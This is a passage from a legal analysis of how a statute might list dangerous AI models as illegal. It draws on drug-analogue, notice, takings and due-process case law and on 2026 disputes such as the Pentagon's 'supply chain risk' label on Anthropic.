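- someone intends it for human consumption

Federal law treats a substance that meets this test as a schedule I drug, even if no official has listed it. A jury decides whether the substance qualifies after the defendant has sold it, so the trial can turn into the dispute between experts that a list is supposed to avoid.

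The statute joins the parts about structure and effect with "or". In *United States v. Forbes*, Babcock (1992) explained why a federal judge should nevertheless require a similar structure in every case. Otherwise, concentrated alcohol and caffeine would be analogues because of their effects, and so would powdered sugar if a seller described it as cocaine. An earlier House bill had included an "and" that the final text inexplicably dropped. In an opinion published by FindLaw, the Second Circuit found that other courts had reached the same conclusion.

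*Forbes* concerned alpha-ethyltryptamine (AET), which the drug company Upjohn had developed as an antidepressant around 1960 and soon withdrew. Prosecutors claimed it was an analogue of two hallucinogens, DMT and DET. One DEA chemist testified that the structures were substantially similar because all three drugs belonged to the tryptamine family. Another DEA chemist looked at a different part of the molecule and disagreed. A federal prosecutor had previously declined to bring the case because of this dispute, and the defendants knew that. Anyone could still buy AET from chemical suppliers.

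Judge Babcock dismissed the charges. He held that the Act was unconstitutionally vague as applied to AET because the defendants could not have found out in advance whether selling it was a crime. He also noted that they weren't the kind of chemists Congress had in mind, since they had bought an existing drug rather than modifying a listed one. DEA later used temporary scheduling to control AET by name, which removed the doubt for future sellers.

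Other defendants have had little success with the same argument. *United States v. Natalie Granberry*, on Midpage, records that the Fifth Circuit had already rejected challenges based on vagueness and delegation. An appeals court decision on Justia rejected a defence that relied directly on *Forbes*. Beam (2002), writing for the Eighth Circuit, upheld a conviction over an analogue of the sedative GHB.

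Chief Judge Wilkins of the Fourth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had sold "Foxy", another alleged analogue of DET. The court accepted that experts can disagree about whether two structures are substantially similar, but it didn't think this made the law too vague to enforce. The trial court's ruling, *United States v. Klecker* (Eastern District of Virginia, 2002), shows why vagueness challenges usually fail. Outside free-speech cases, judges ask whether the law was clear enough on the defendant's own facts, so someone whose conduct is plainly covered can't win by describing a hypothetical case in which the law would be unclear.

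### What must the seller of an analogue know?

Babcock had also relied on his reading that the Act didn't require a seller to know about the similarity. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden had supplied a video store with "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine, under names such as "Speed" and "The New Up". Some were labeled as not for human consumption. The trial judge told the jury that McFadden had to know he was distributing a substance with the relevant effects and intend people to consume it, but not that he had to know it was controlled or had a similar structure.

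The Supreme Court held that this was not enough. According to the opinion on FindLaw, prosecutors can prove the required knowledge in two ways. They can show that the defendant knew federal drug law controlled the substance, even if the defendant didn't know what it was. Or they can show that the defendant knew the features that made it an analogue, even if the defendant had never heard of the Analogue Act. The Court added that requiring knowledge reduces the problem of vagueness, and sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the faulty instruction had mattered.

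Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but doubted that knowing a drug's identity should always be enough to convict. Heroin's legal status is common knowledge, but few people know that the cough suppressant hydrocodone is controlled and dextromethorphan, another cough suppressant, is not. The names of AI models are even less familiar, so a drafter who wants to protect honest users should require knowledge of the legal restriction as well as the model's identity.

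A few months later, Gorsuch (2015) applied the ruling as an appeals judge in *United States v. Makkar*. Iqbal Makkar and Gaurav Sehgal ran a convenience store in Oklahoma that sold incense containing an alleged analogue of a synthetic cannabis-like drug. They had offered to let state officers test the incense and to stop selling it until the results came back. The prosecution presented no evidence that the men knew anything about the incense's chemistry. Instead, it persuaded the trial judge to let the jury infer that, because the men knew about a similar effect, they also knew about a similar chemical structure.

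Gorsuch rejected the inference, because Tylenol and aspirin both relieve pain but most scientists put them in different chemical groups. The court threw out the convictions and held that the trial judge should also have let the jury hear about the offer to have the incense tested. It left the constitutional question undecided, but Gorsuch called the meaning of "substantially similar" an "open question" and compared the Act with a sentencing clause that the Supreme Court had just struck down as vague.

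The Fourth Circuit has since acknowledged those doubts, suggesting in an opinion on FindLaw that the Act's vagueness might deserve consideration in a suitable case. It rejected the challenge before it because the defendant had raised the point too late. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Felman, Yanes and Breslow, 2024) asked the Supreme Court to examine the test. The Act therefore remains usable, but a drafter shouldn't assume that the same wording would be as safe in a field with less agreement about how to measure similarity.

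### An analogue clause for AI models

The hardest term to translate is "structure". The safest substitute is probably the model's origin, because the Analogue Act was aimed at people who start with a listed drug and alter it. Defining structure as architecture, the way a model's layers and connections are arranged, would cover far too much. It would include OpenLLaMA, for example, which has the same architecture as Meta's Llama although its developers trained it independently. Defining structure as the weights would miss models distilled from A's answers.

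Exact and quantised copies could fall under the listing itself, as a drug's salts do. Congress could then write an analogue clause for more heavily altered models:

> An unlisted model is an analogue of a listed model if (a) a person made it from the listed model's weights, or trained it on that model's outputs to reproduce the capability that led to the listing; (b) it has that capability to a substantially similar or greater degree under the tests published with the listing; and (c) a person supplies it to others for any purpose except authorised testing.

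Model B meets part (a), because the hospital made it from A. Part (b) depends on whether training on medical text preserved the dangerous capability, which someone would have to test. The hospital doesn't meet part (c) while it runs B only for its own staff. If it publishes B for other hospitals, it could commit the offence.

Under *McFadden*, a prosecutor would also have to prove that the hospital knew B was restricted, or that it knew both where B came from and what it could do. A hospital that had downloaded a model called MedHelper, with no stated parent, might know none of this. A jury should not treat knowledge of B's origin as automatic proof that the hospital knew B was dangerous. That inference is more reasonable than the one in *Makkar*, because a lightly fine-tuned model usually keeps most of its parent's abilities, but the prosecutor would still have to prove the two facts separately.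 A hospital that had asked the agency to test B could use that request in its defence.

Part (c) replaces the human consumption requirement with a test of who can get the model, so a developer couldn't avoid it by labelling a public download "for research only". McFadden labelled his products "not for human consumption", which shows how readily sellers would try this.

Another drug case suggests a gap in the clause. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the Act's application to GBL, a chemical that has no effect of its own but quickly turns into GHB inside the body. An AI developer could similarly publish an adapter, a small file of changes that does nothing until a user adds it to another model. If the adapter turns a harmless public model into one equivalent to A, and the supplier intends people to combine the two, Congress should treat supplying the adapter as supplying the resulting model.

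Model C would fall outside the clause because its developer used neither A's weights nor A's outputs. The developer could keep selling C until the agency listed it separately. If investigators found that the developer had secretly trained C on A's answers to copy the dangerous capability, part (a) would apply, but proving this would involve all the difficulties that Rawat and colleagues found.

### Should a similar effect be enough?

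Someone worried about biological weapons may find it absurd to leave C on sale. If C gives a terrorist the same help as A, how the company trained it makes no difference to the victims. Congress could respond by deleting part (a), so that any model with a substantially similar capability would be an analogue.

But rival models tend to gain similar abilities. Suppose model A completes 60% of the agency's weapons-related tasks when the agency lists it, and no other model completes more than 40%. A year later, six companies have models that score about 60%. All six would be illegal analogues, even if no official had examined them and their developers had copied nothing. If one scored 52%, a jury would have to decide whether that score was substantially similar, and the answer could depend on which software tools the testers had connected to the model.

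Covering all six may be justified, because each may be as dangerous as A. But a decision about one product would then ban most of the industry's leading products, and it would be better for the agency or Congress to make that broader decision openly. The clause would also keep making new models illegal even after a harmless public source began providing the same help.

A moving standard, such as the one the European Commission applies to systemic risk, would have the opposite fault, because a model that can help someone make nerve gas doesn't become safe when a better model appears. A moving standard suits extra duties for market leaders, but a criminal test should set a fixed level of dangerous help.

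A shared architecture is very weak evidence that a model is dangerous, since developers can train the same design for almost any purpose. Shared weights are much better evidence, because a modified copy starts with the original's capabilities, though further training may remove or strengthen the dangerous one. It therefore makes sense to treat a model as an analogue of a listed model only if it derives from the listed model's weights and testing shows that it has the dangerous capability.

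For C, a class listing based on a published test and a fixed score would be clearer than the words "substantially similar". It would still be harder to apply than the fentanyl description, and developers might train their models to score just below the cutoff. Congress could use the score to trigger a civil duty to report the model and submit it for testing, and reserve criminal penalties for anyone who deployed C after the agency listed it by name.

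## What notice is due when a model is listed after release?

The government must publish a listing where the people it binds can find it, and it can punish only what they do after the listing takes effect. The Constitution probably requires little more for companies that develop or host models. A fair statute would better protect people who merely use a model or have an old copy on a hard drive, by making the prosecutor prove that they knew about the listing and by giving existing users time to stop.

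### Can people find the listing?

US agencies publish their rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Publication there gives constructive notice, meaning the law treats everyone subject to a rule as knowing what it says, even if they have never read it. In *United States v. Caseer* (2005), the Sixth Circuit accepted this principle but applied it only to a rule's text, not to the explanatory notes the agency prints with it.

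The case concerned khat, a shrub. People in East Africa and the Arabian Peninsula chew its stems and leaves as a mild stimulant. In 1993 DEA put cathinone, khat's main active chemical, in schedule I. The schedule gave four other chemical names for cathinone and named other plants, such as peyote, but did not mention khat. Only the explanatory notes linked khat to cathinone. Daahir Caseer, who worked for a Nashville taxi company, had arranged for an acquaintance to bring khat from Amsterdam. He argued that nobody of ordinary intelligence could have learned from the schedule that khat was illegal. Judge Moore largely agreed, comparing the schedule to a text in a foreign language. She had looked up cathinone in three leading dictionaries and found no entry.

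An AI agency could easily make the same mistake by listing Model A under its developer's internal version number when the public knows it only through a popular app. The rule itself, rather than the notes, should therefore include the names the public uses.

A criminal law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives police and prosecutors so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. The Sixth Circuit noted that the Supreme Court regards arbitrary enforcement as the more important concern, since few people read statutes. Courts tolerate less vagueness in laws with criminal penalties than in those with civil ones. They tolerate more in business regulation, because they expect companies to look up the rules, and they accept technical terms that people in the trade understand. But a law that applies to the general public must be clear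 to people without that knowledge.

A listing that names Model A should pass this test. A class listing of every model above a certain score on a biology test might be clear to a developer with its own testing laboratory, but a hospital would learn almost nothing from it. That is another reason to make criminal liability depend on a listing by name, at least for anyone who isn't a developer.

Publication isn't always enough notice, even when the rule is clear. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court considered a Los Angeles ordinance that made it a crime for people with felony convictions to stay in the city for more than five days without registering. Virginia Lambert had lived there for over seven years and said she didn't know she had to register. The Court reversed her conviction because she had only remained in the city, which would not have prompted her to ask about a registration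 law. If a statute banned possession of listed models, someone who had downloaded A in April and forgotten about it could make a similar argument.

*Lambert* is a narrow precedent, though. Justice Felix Frankfurter predicted in dissent that it would remain an isolated exception, and courts have rarely extended it. A company that sells access to A could hardly rely on *Lambert*, because it is actively doing business in a field where it knows the government lists models.

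A private letter, like the one that restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, gives its recipient actual notice. But it is a poor basis for a criminal rule that binds the public, because a reseller who hasn't seen the letter has no way to look up the rule. If Congress wants the agency to act by letter in an emergency, it should limit criminal liability to people who have received the letter or know about it, and keep that limit in place until the agency publishes the listing.

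Whether classified criteria are a problem depends on how the statute uses them. If an agency used them to choose models and then published the names, everyone could find out which models were illegal, although developers couldn't predict the next listing and outsiders couldn't check whether the agency treated competitors alike. But if the statute banned every model that met the classified criteria, named or not, nobody outside the government could tell whether a model was legal. A court would be very unlikely to uphold a conviction under that law.

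### The missing ricin

Courts may also hold the government to the exact wording of a list, even when it is obviously wrong. In February 2017, William Christopher Gibbs drove to a Georgia hospital after apparently getting ricin, a poison made from castor beans, on himself. The House Judiciary Committee's *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* (2019) reports that police found a substance in his car that tested positive for ricin. Prosecutors charged him with possessing a "select agent" without registration, a crime that carries up to five years in prison.

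The statute defined select agents as those listed in sections 73.4 and 73.5 of the federal public health regulations. Congress had inserted those numbers in 2004. Three months later, HHS rearranged its regulations and moved the list that included ricin to section 73.3.

Judge Richard Story dismissed the ricin charge in September 2018. The statute cited section 73.5 as a list of dangerous agents, but that section was a list of exemptions. emptywheel's *In Dismissing Ricin Charge Against White Supremacist, Judge Throws Enforcement of Bioterrorism* (2018) reproduces much of the order. Story reasoned that a definition is complete when a statute says what a term "means" rather than what it "includes". He added that Congress had not corrected the reference in 14 years and might have had reasons for leaving ricin out. It seems very unlikely that Congress had such reasons, because, as emptywheel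 pointed out, the same reading also removed smallpox from the offence.

Story noted that possessing ricin for use as a weapon was still a crime under another statute. The US Congress corrected the error on 25 July 2019, ten months after the dismissal, and the law now refers to the whole of part 73 instead of two sections.

One trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts, and another judge might have been more willing to overlook a numbering mistake. But an AI statute can avoid the issue by defining a listed model as any model on the agency's current published list, without giving a section number or web address. The agency also needs to check the entries, because if it writes "A 2.1" when it means "A 2.0", a defendant who deployed 2.0 will have a good argument for acquittal.

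### What must the defendant know?

Suppose an accounting firm offers its clients a chatbot that runs on a model rented from a provider through an API. In July, without telling the firm, the provider replaces an unlisted model with Model A, which the agency listed on 1 June. If offering the chatbot counts as deploying the model, the firm's guilt depends on what state of mind the statute requires. The table covers the case where the firm keeps the chatbot running.

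| What the prosecutor must prove | The firm doesn't know about the switch | It knows the model is A, but not that A is listed | It knows both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The firm knew the model was listed | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |
| The firm knew the model was A | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Neither | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

*United States v. International Minerals* (1971) supports the approach in the second row. A company had shipped corrosive acid without the description that a federal regulation required on the shipping papers. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors did not have to prove the company knew about the regulation, because anyone who knowingly handles dangerous acid should expect rules about it. The Court added that someone who honestly thought they were shipping distilled water would not be guilty. The accounting firm is in the same position as that shipper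 until it learns about the switch.

*Staples v. United States* (1994) protects people who don't know what makes their property illegal. Harold Staples owned a rifle with parts that let it fire automatically, which made it a machine gun under federal law. He said it had never done so when he used it. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew it could fire automatically. Many Americans lawfully own guns, so merely having one doesn't warn the owner of a special restriction. The Court was also reluctant to read the statute as allowing a ten-year prison sentence for an honest mistake.

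*International Minerals* is the better comparison for the developer of a frontier model, which tests its models for dangerous abilities and probably has lawyers who follow the agency's announcements. The accounting firm uses a chatbot to explain tax forms, and nothing about that work suggests that the model might be illegal, so the firm's position is much closer to that of Staples.

The wording of the offence also matters. According to LexPlug's *McFadden v. United States*, the Supreme Court distinguished *Staples* in its 2015 ruling on drug analogues because the machine-gun law defined the weapon by its physical features, while the drug law depended on whether a substance was controlled. An offence of knowingly deploying "a listed model" seems closer to the drug law. A court might therefore require that the defendant had some knowledge of the model's legal status, even if Congress didn't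 say so explicitly.

Requiring proof that the defendant knew about the listing would make some prosecutions harder. In *Caseer*, the trial judge inferred knowledge from Federal Register notices, earlier court cases, khat's stimulant effect and Caseer's awareness that customs officers might confiscate it. The Sixth Circuit found this evidence insufficient and reversed his conviction. Nobody had shown that Caseer had read any of the notices or cases. Khat's effect resembled that of coffee, and customs officers seize many goods that aren't controlled drugs.

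In *United States v. Daahir Caseer* (Cetient), Judge Holschuh argued that the schedule of controlled substances had failed to give fair warning about khat, and that requiring proof of knowledge did not fix this. Judge Moore and Chief Judge Boggs held that it did, because someone who had failed to understand the obscure wording could not then be convicted. Boggs also thought there was enough evidence that Caseer knew khat was a controlled substance.

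The Seventh Circuit reached a similar conclusion in 2013, when it upheld a khat conviction partly because the prosecution had to prove actual knowledge, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Mire* (2013). Judge William Bauer, quoted by Courthouse News, observed that some khat leaves contain neither controlled chemical, so the legality of khat depends on each leaf's composition. A company that rents access to an AI model has a similar problem, because the product can look the same after the provider has replaced the model.

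### What would strict liability change?

If liability were strict as to both the model's identity and its listing, the accounting firm would be guilty as soon as its provider switched models, even if the firm had read the Federal Register every morning. An obscurely worded listing would also be easier to challenge as vague, because the statute would lack the knowledge requirement that saved the drug schedule in *Caseer*.

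The best argument for strict liability is that it would make businesses ask which models they are using, when a careless company could otherwise benefit from not knowing. But a company that suspects its provider has switched to A and deliberately avoids finding out already risks conviction, because federal courts can treat such avoidance as knowledge. Strict liability would mainly extend punishment to people who suspected nothing.

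It would also achieve little against the developers that matter most, because an agency can send its decision to A's developer on the day it lists the model, which makes knowledge easy to prove. The accounting firm can ask its provider which model it is running, but usually can't inspect the provider's servers. A better rule would require providers to tell customers before changing the underlying model, with civil fines for those that don't. The notice would protect honest customers and be good evidence against any who kept using a listed model.

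### Model A before and after 1 June

Article I of the Constitution forbids ex post facto laws, including laws that punish an act that was innocent when done. A's developer released the model on 1 March, three months before the listing, so Congress can't make that release a crime afterwards. Gibbs benefited from the same principle. FindLaw reports that Georgia's legislature added ricin to the state's own list after his arrest, but that the state could not charge him retroactively.

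Continuing to do something after it becomes illegal is a new act. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court let Georgia ban possession of alcohol that the owner had bought lawfully before the ban. The owner's crime was keeping the alcohol after the ban. A listing could likewise forbid people to keep serving, using or even possessing Model A, so what each person has to do depends on which of these the offence covers.

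| | Before 1 June | From 1 June, if the offence covers only supplying A | From 1 June, if it also covers use and possession |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Release and service are lawful | Must stop serving A and take down the download page | Must also stop internal use and delete its copies, unless authorised |
| Cloud host | Lawful | Must stop offering A to customers | Must also delete copies it controls |
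| Hospital running Model B | Lawful | Can keep running B for its own staff | Must stop and delete B, if the listing covers derivatives |
| Person who downloaded A | Lawful | Can keep the file but can't share it | Must delete the file |

The developer published the weights on 1 March, but anyone who downloads them from its page on 2 June receives a new copy. Leaving the page up after the listing would therefore count as continuing to supply A. If strangers have already copied the weights to other websites, the developer isn't responsible for those downloads unless it helps them.

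A cloud host that offers A in a catalogue of models knows what it is supplying and can remove the model. A host that only rents out computers may not know that a customer is running A, and a duty to find out would mean inspecting customers' private files. A more reasonable rule would require such a host to act when it learns that a particular customer is offering A to the public.

The hospital has the most to lose from an abrupt change. If its doctors use B to summarise patients' records, switching B off overnight could harm patients, and replacing it could take months. The person who downloaded A may not even know about the listing. A possession offence would cover both the hospital and the downloader, but it would be hard to enforce against private copies and would raise the problem in *Lambert*. Congress should probably limit the crime to supplying a listed model, unless the model is so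 dangerous that a single hidden copy is a serious threat.

An agency could also create an ex post facto problem by describing its decision badly. If it announced that model A had always met the statute's definition of an illegal model, it would imply that the release on 1 March was a crime. That would come close to punishing people retroactively, and it would probably be unfair enough to violate due process. The agency should state in the listing that the prohibition is new and takes effect on a specified date.

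### Ninety days to destroy a bump stock

The bump-stock rule is a useful precedent because it made a product illegal after hundreds of thousands of people had bought it. After a gunman used bump stocks to kill 58 people in Las Vegas in October 2017, the federal firearms bureau (ATF) reversed its earlier decisions that many of these devices were legal. ATF published *Bump-Stock-Type Devices* on 26 December 2018 and gave owners until 26 March 2019 to destroy their devices or abandon them at an ATF office. Owners who missed the deadline faced criminal penalties for a "knowing" violation, according to FindLaw.

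Attentive owners had about 15 months' warning of the change, rather than just 90 days, because the Justice Department asked for public comments in December 2017 and published a proposed rule in March 2018. But the government couldn't notify owners individually, because sellers had not done background checks and the devices had no serial numbers. One objector to the rule estimated that about 520,000 people could become criminals without personal notice. The government would find it just as hard to identify people who have downloaded a model's weights.

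Commenters also objected that the rule was retroactive. ATF described it as a clarification of what Congress had banned in 1986, which seemed to mean that owners had been breaking the law since they bought their devices. In response to a related objection, ATF said that current owners were not acting unlawfully unless they kept their devices after the effective date. That was a sensible way to treat people who had relied on its earlier decisions, but an odd position if the devices had been illegal all along.

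A grace period gives sellers time to clear their stock. Slide Fire, which said it had controlled the whole US market, let a retailer sell its remaining bump stocks until the ban took effect. The retailer still had 73,000 on the last day. A grace period for a downloadable AI model would be more dangerous, because the supply is unlimited and criminals would learn from the announcement which model to download. The agency should therefore stop new downloads as soon as it lists a model, and give extra time only to existing users.

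### Would the government owe compensation?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The Department of Justice announced that bump-stock owners would receive no compensation. In the rule, ATF argued that governments can ban dangerous items without paying for them, citing a 1928 decision that let Virginia order the destruction of diseased cedar trees to protect nearby apple orchards. ATF estimated that the rule would cost $312.1 million over ten years, including $102.5 million in lost property.

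The government won the first compensation suits over the bump stock rule. After the Supreme Court struck down the rule in 2024 for misreading the statute, courts allowed some claims to go ahead. In *Lane v. United States*, a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas ruled in June 2025 that a man who had owned three bump stocks could proceed with his claim, and described owning the devices as "legal one day illegal the next".

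Slide Fire has far more at stake. It says that it had to destroy more than 85,000 devices worth between $350 and $1,200 each, which would put its loss at roughly $30 million to $102 million. In *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (June 2026), the US Court of Federal Claims let it continue with claims for the devices, the cost of destroying them and the lost use of ten patents, a trademark and a copyright. The court held that an order to destroy property can be a taking even if officials never touch the property. It has not yet awarded any money.

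These cases are only partly relevant to a valid AI listing. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that the owners had no property right to be free from a legally valid interpretation of the machine-gun ban. Their claims revived only after the interpretation turned out to be invalid. An AI agency with clear authority from Congress would be in a stronger position than ATF, as long as the listing was lawful.

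The kind of order also matters. An order to delete every copy of Model A would most resemble the bump-stock rule. An order to stop serving A would leave the developer with the weights, and a court would usually weigh the financial loss, the developer's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the nature of the government's action. A company that had spent a billion dollars training A before Congress passed the listing law would have a better claim than one that trained it afterward, knowing the risk. Mark and Scher also warn that the government may have to compensate developers for restricting a model's release.

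### Protecting people who relied on a lawful model

A delayed effective date is the simplest protection. Unless Congress provides otherwise, US agencies must normally publish a new rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, although they can skip the wait for good cause. Mark and Scher cite a 1974 case in which a gasoline shortage was good cause. For Model A, the agency could stop new downloads on 1 June, allow the developer a few days to shut down its service safely, and give hospitals 90 days to replace the model. The schedule should depend on the danger. If Model A can help a novice start an epidemic, 90 more days of public access would be hard to defend, but a hospital that restricts access to its own trained staff poses much less risk.

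A safe harbour would go further by letting existing users continue indefinitely. Congress did this in 1986, when it banned new machine guns for private owners but exempted those that people already lawfully possessed. The US Court of Federal Claims says Congress included the exemption partly to avoid paying a large amount of compensation. The exemption fixed the number of legal machine guns, and their price rose. ATF says this encouraged inventors to develop devices that imitated automatic fire, including bump stocks.

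The same exemption would not work for copies of a model. A machine gun made in 1985 has its own serial number, but a copy of A made in April is identical to one made in August. Congress should exempt registered users instead of old copies. The hospital could register within the 90 days, state what it uses B for and promise not to share the weights. It could then keep using B unless the agency found a specific reason to stop it.

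The law should require developers to do only what they can. They can shut down their own services, take down download pages, warn known customers and ask other websites to remove copies of the model. Threatening their executives with prison over copies on strangers' computers would not make anyone safer. Warning customers would also help prosecutors, because a customer who had been warned could hardly deny knowing about the listing.

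Listing a model before release would avoid most of these difficulties, because nobody would yet have built a business or a hospital system on it. The developer would know from the start that selling the model was illegal, and there would be no public copies to recall. But testing before release will miss some dangers. If someone discovers after release that a new software tool lets the model design a pathogen, the agency will have to list a model that thousands of people already have.

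## How could a developer or a defendant challenge a listing?

A developer could object before the listing takes effect, sue afterwards, or ask the agency to remove the model later. Someone charged with deploying a listed model might also be able to challenge the listing at trial, though courts have disagreed about how extensive that challenge can be. The jury would decide whether the model was on the list, but almost never whether it was dangerous.

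### When must the agency hear the developer first?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. An agency that makes a general rule doesn't owe each affected person a hearing. In 1915 the Supreme Court rejected a Denver property owner's demand to be heard before Colorado raised every valuation in the city. Someone has a much stronger claim to a hearing when officials single them out based on their particular facts. A listing of Model A would bind everyone, but it would depend on tests of one company's product, so the developer would probably have a right to be heard. A listing of a whole class of models looks more like the Denver increase, so each developer's claim to a hearing would probably be weaker.

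Mark and Scher call the due-process concerns about approval regulation negligible, though they advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Their assessment seems right when the developer is still waiting for permission. By 1 June, however, A's developer has been selling a lawful product for three months, and the listing would end those lawful sales.

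To decide how much process someone is due, courts use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which George Eldridge objected that officials had stopped his disability benefits without a hearing. They weigh three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the burden of the extra safeguards

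Eldridge lost, partly because the decision rested on doctors' written reports and he could get back pay if he won a later hearing. A's developer has a better case on the first two factors. It could lose most of its revenue, and customers who leave may not come back. Tests of a model can also give misleading results, and the developer often knows the model better than the testers do. A written reply might expose a mistake within a day or two.

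The third factor can outweigh the other two. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could seize and destroy food it considered rotten without first giving the storage company a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. In 1981 it upheld a law that allowed the immediate closure of surface mines that endangered the public. The law gave inspectors specific standards and mine operators a prompt hearing. If tests showed that A could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the agency could probably suspend A at once and hear the developer soon afterwards. It would need evidence of that particular danger, because courts have refused to excuse a lack of notice when officials merely mention national security.

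### Iranian exiles and an Oregon wind farm

Two decisions of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, set out what the government must do for someone it designates as a security threat. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the Secretary of State had designated two Iranian opposition groups as a single foreign terrorist organisation without notifying them first. The designation froze their American funds and made it a crime to give them material support.

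The court held that once the Secretary had tentatively decided to designate the groups, she had to notify them, show them the unclassified evidence and let them reply, at least in writing. She could withhold classified evidence. The court left the designation in force while she took these steps.

*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) applied the same rule to business property. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, near airspace the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments that reviews foreign takeovers, saw a security risk, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. The D.C. Circuit held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the order. The court didn't decide whether the wind farms were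 a threat, and the two sides later settled.

In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit extended this rule to a published list. Hesai makes laser sensors for cars, and the Defense Department had listed it as a "Chinese military company". Hesai had a protected interest because the list damaged its reputation and automatically excluded it from some government contracts. *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation* (McNabb, 2026) reports that DJI, a drone maker on the same list, lost its due-process claim four days earlier. DJI had argued only that the label shut it out of its trade. A developer facing a criminal listing should be able to show a protected interest more easily than either company, because the listing would directly remove the developer's right to deploy its model.

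### Which evidence, and how soon?

Under these cases, the agency would have to give A's developer the unclassified test results and the reasons for the proposed listing. To challenge the listing, the developer would need to know roughly what the testers asked A to do, which tools they gave it and how they scored the answers. Some of this would be classified, since a list of prompts that produce a weapon recipe is dangerous, but the agency could summarise it. The agency could also show the full results to any of the developer's staff who have security clearances. Some AI companies already have such staff.

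In *Hesai*, the government argued that advance notice would let companies hide their foreign ties by moving assets or concealing their owners. The court agreed that this risk could justify acting without notice, but it required the government to show a "particularized" need. The government hadn't explained how a warning would help Hesai, a publicly traded company that already knew the department was interested in it. The court contrasted an older case about a yacht, which its holder could have sailed away or hidden if warned of the seizure.

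A downloadable model is much more like the yacht. If the agency gave 30 days' notice that it might list A, thousands of people could copy the weights in that time. The agency could therefore reasonably close the download page first and share its evidence the same day. It would have less reason to act first if A ran only on its developer's servers, unless the developer threatened to publish the weights or customers were already using A to cause harm.

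The agency couldn't defeat the challenge by arguing that a reply would have made no difference. The D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai even though the company hadn't identified the evidence it would have submitted, because without a proper procedure nobody could know whether the evidence would have changed the Secretary's mind.

### Suing after the listing

Unless the listing statute created its own route to court, A's developer could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. A judge can set aside a decision that exceeds the agency's powers, omits a required step or is "arbitrary and capricious". A decision is arbitrary and capricious if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. Drug law has its own route for permanent listings, which gives anyone aggrieved 30 days to petition an appeals court. The court must accept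 DEA's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them.

Judges are most reluctant to second-guess an agency's predictions at the edge of scientific knowledge, as the Supreme Court explained in a 1983 case about nuclear waste, so they would not rerun the tests on A. The developer would do better to show that the agency ignored its reply, departed from its published methods or misread the statute. Since 2024, courts have had to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to the agency's reading.

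Lester Grinspoon, a Harvard psychiatrist, won this kind of argument against DEA in 1987. DEA had put MDMA (ecstasy) in schedule I because it believed a drug without FDA approval couldn't have an accepted medical use. An appeals court held that this was the wrong test and set the listing aside. DEA applied a new test and listed MDMA again within months. To avoid a gap in the listing, a court can send a faulty decision back to the agency without cancelling it, as the D.C. Circuit did with the Iranian groups.

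A correct listing may also become wrong later. Any interested person can ask DEA to remove a drug from the schedules, but the process can take decades. Campaigners petitioned about marijuana in 1972, and the litigation ended in 1994 with the drug still in schedule I. One of the Iranian groups, the People's Mojahedin, asked the State Department to revoke its designation. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit held that the department had refused without letting the group answer the unclassified evidence. Two years later the department still hadn't made a new decision, so the court gave it four months, and it removed the group just before the deadline. An AI statute should itself set a deadline for deciding these requests. It should also let the developer argue from the beginning that the listing was a mistake, whereas the EU's reassessment procedure requires new reasons.

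Export-control decisions are exempt from ordinary judicial review, which blocks most of these routes. A company could still bring a due-process claim, because the Supreme Court doesn't read a statute as barring constitutional claims unless its language is very clear. It could also argue that officials acted entirely outside their powers, but the Court said in 2025 that this argument rarely succeeds. Legion dropped its suit over Fable 5 before any judge had to consider how much review remained.

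### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label

Anthropic's litigation against the Defense Department is the most direct test so far of an AI company's right to be heard. The label at issue followed a dispute over military uses of Claude. It excluded the company from defence work but didn't stop the public from using the model.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth relied on two statutes, so there are two cases. Section 3252 of title 10 operates entirely within the Pentagon. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 normally gives a company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, according to Lawfare, but Hegseth invoked an urgent national security interest and acted immediately. Anthropic received notice on 4 March 2026, but Anthropic (2026) says in its brief that the formal determination behind the notice arrived only on 19 March.

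| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Blocks the section 3252 label and related orders for the time being |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the label under the 2018 Act, but speeds up the case |
| 27 August | Federal district court in California | Rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the label under the 2018 Act by 2–1 |

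The August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), shows how a hearing could have prevented a technical mistake. The government based its whole case for the label on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before use. The government eventually stopped defending the claim.

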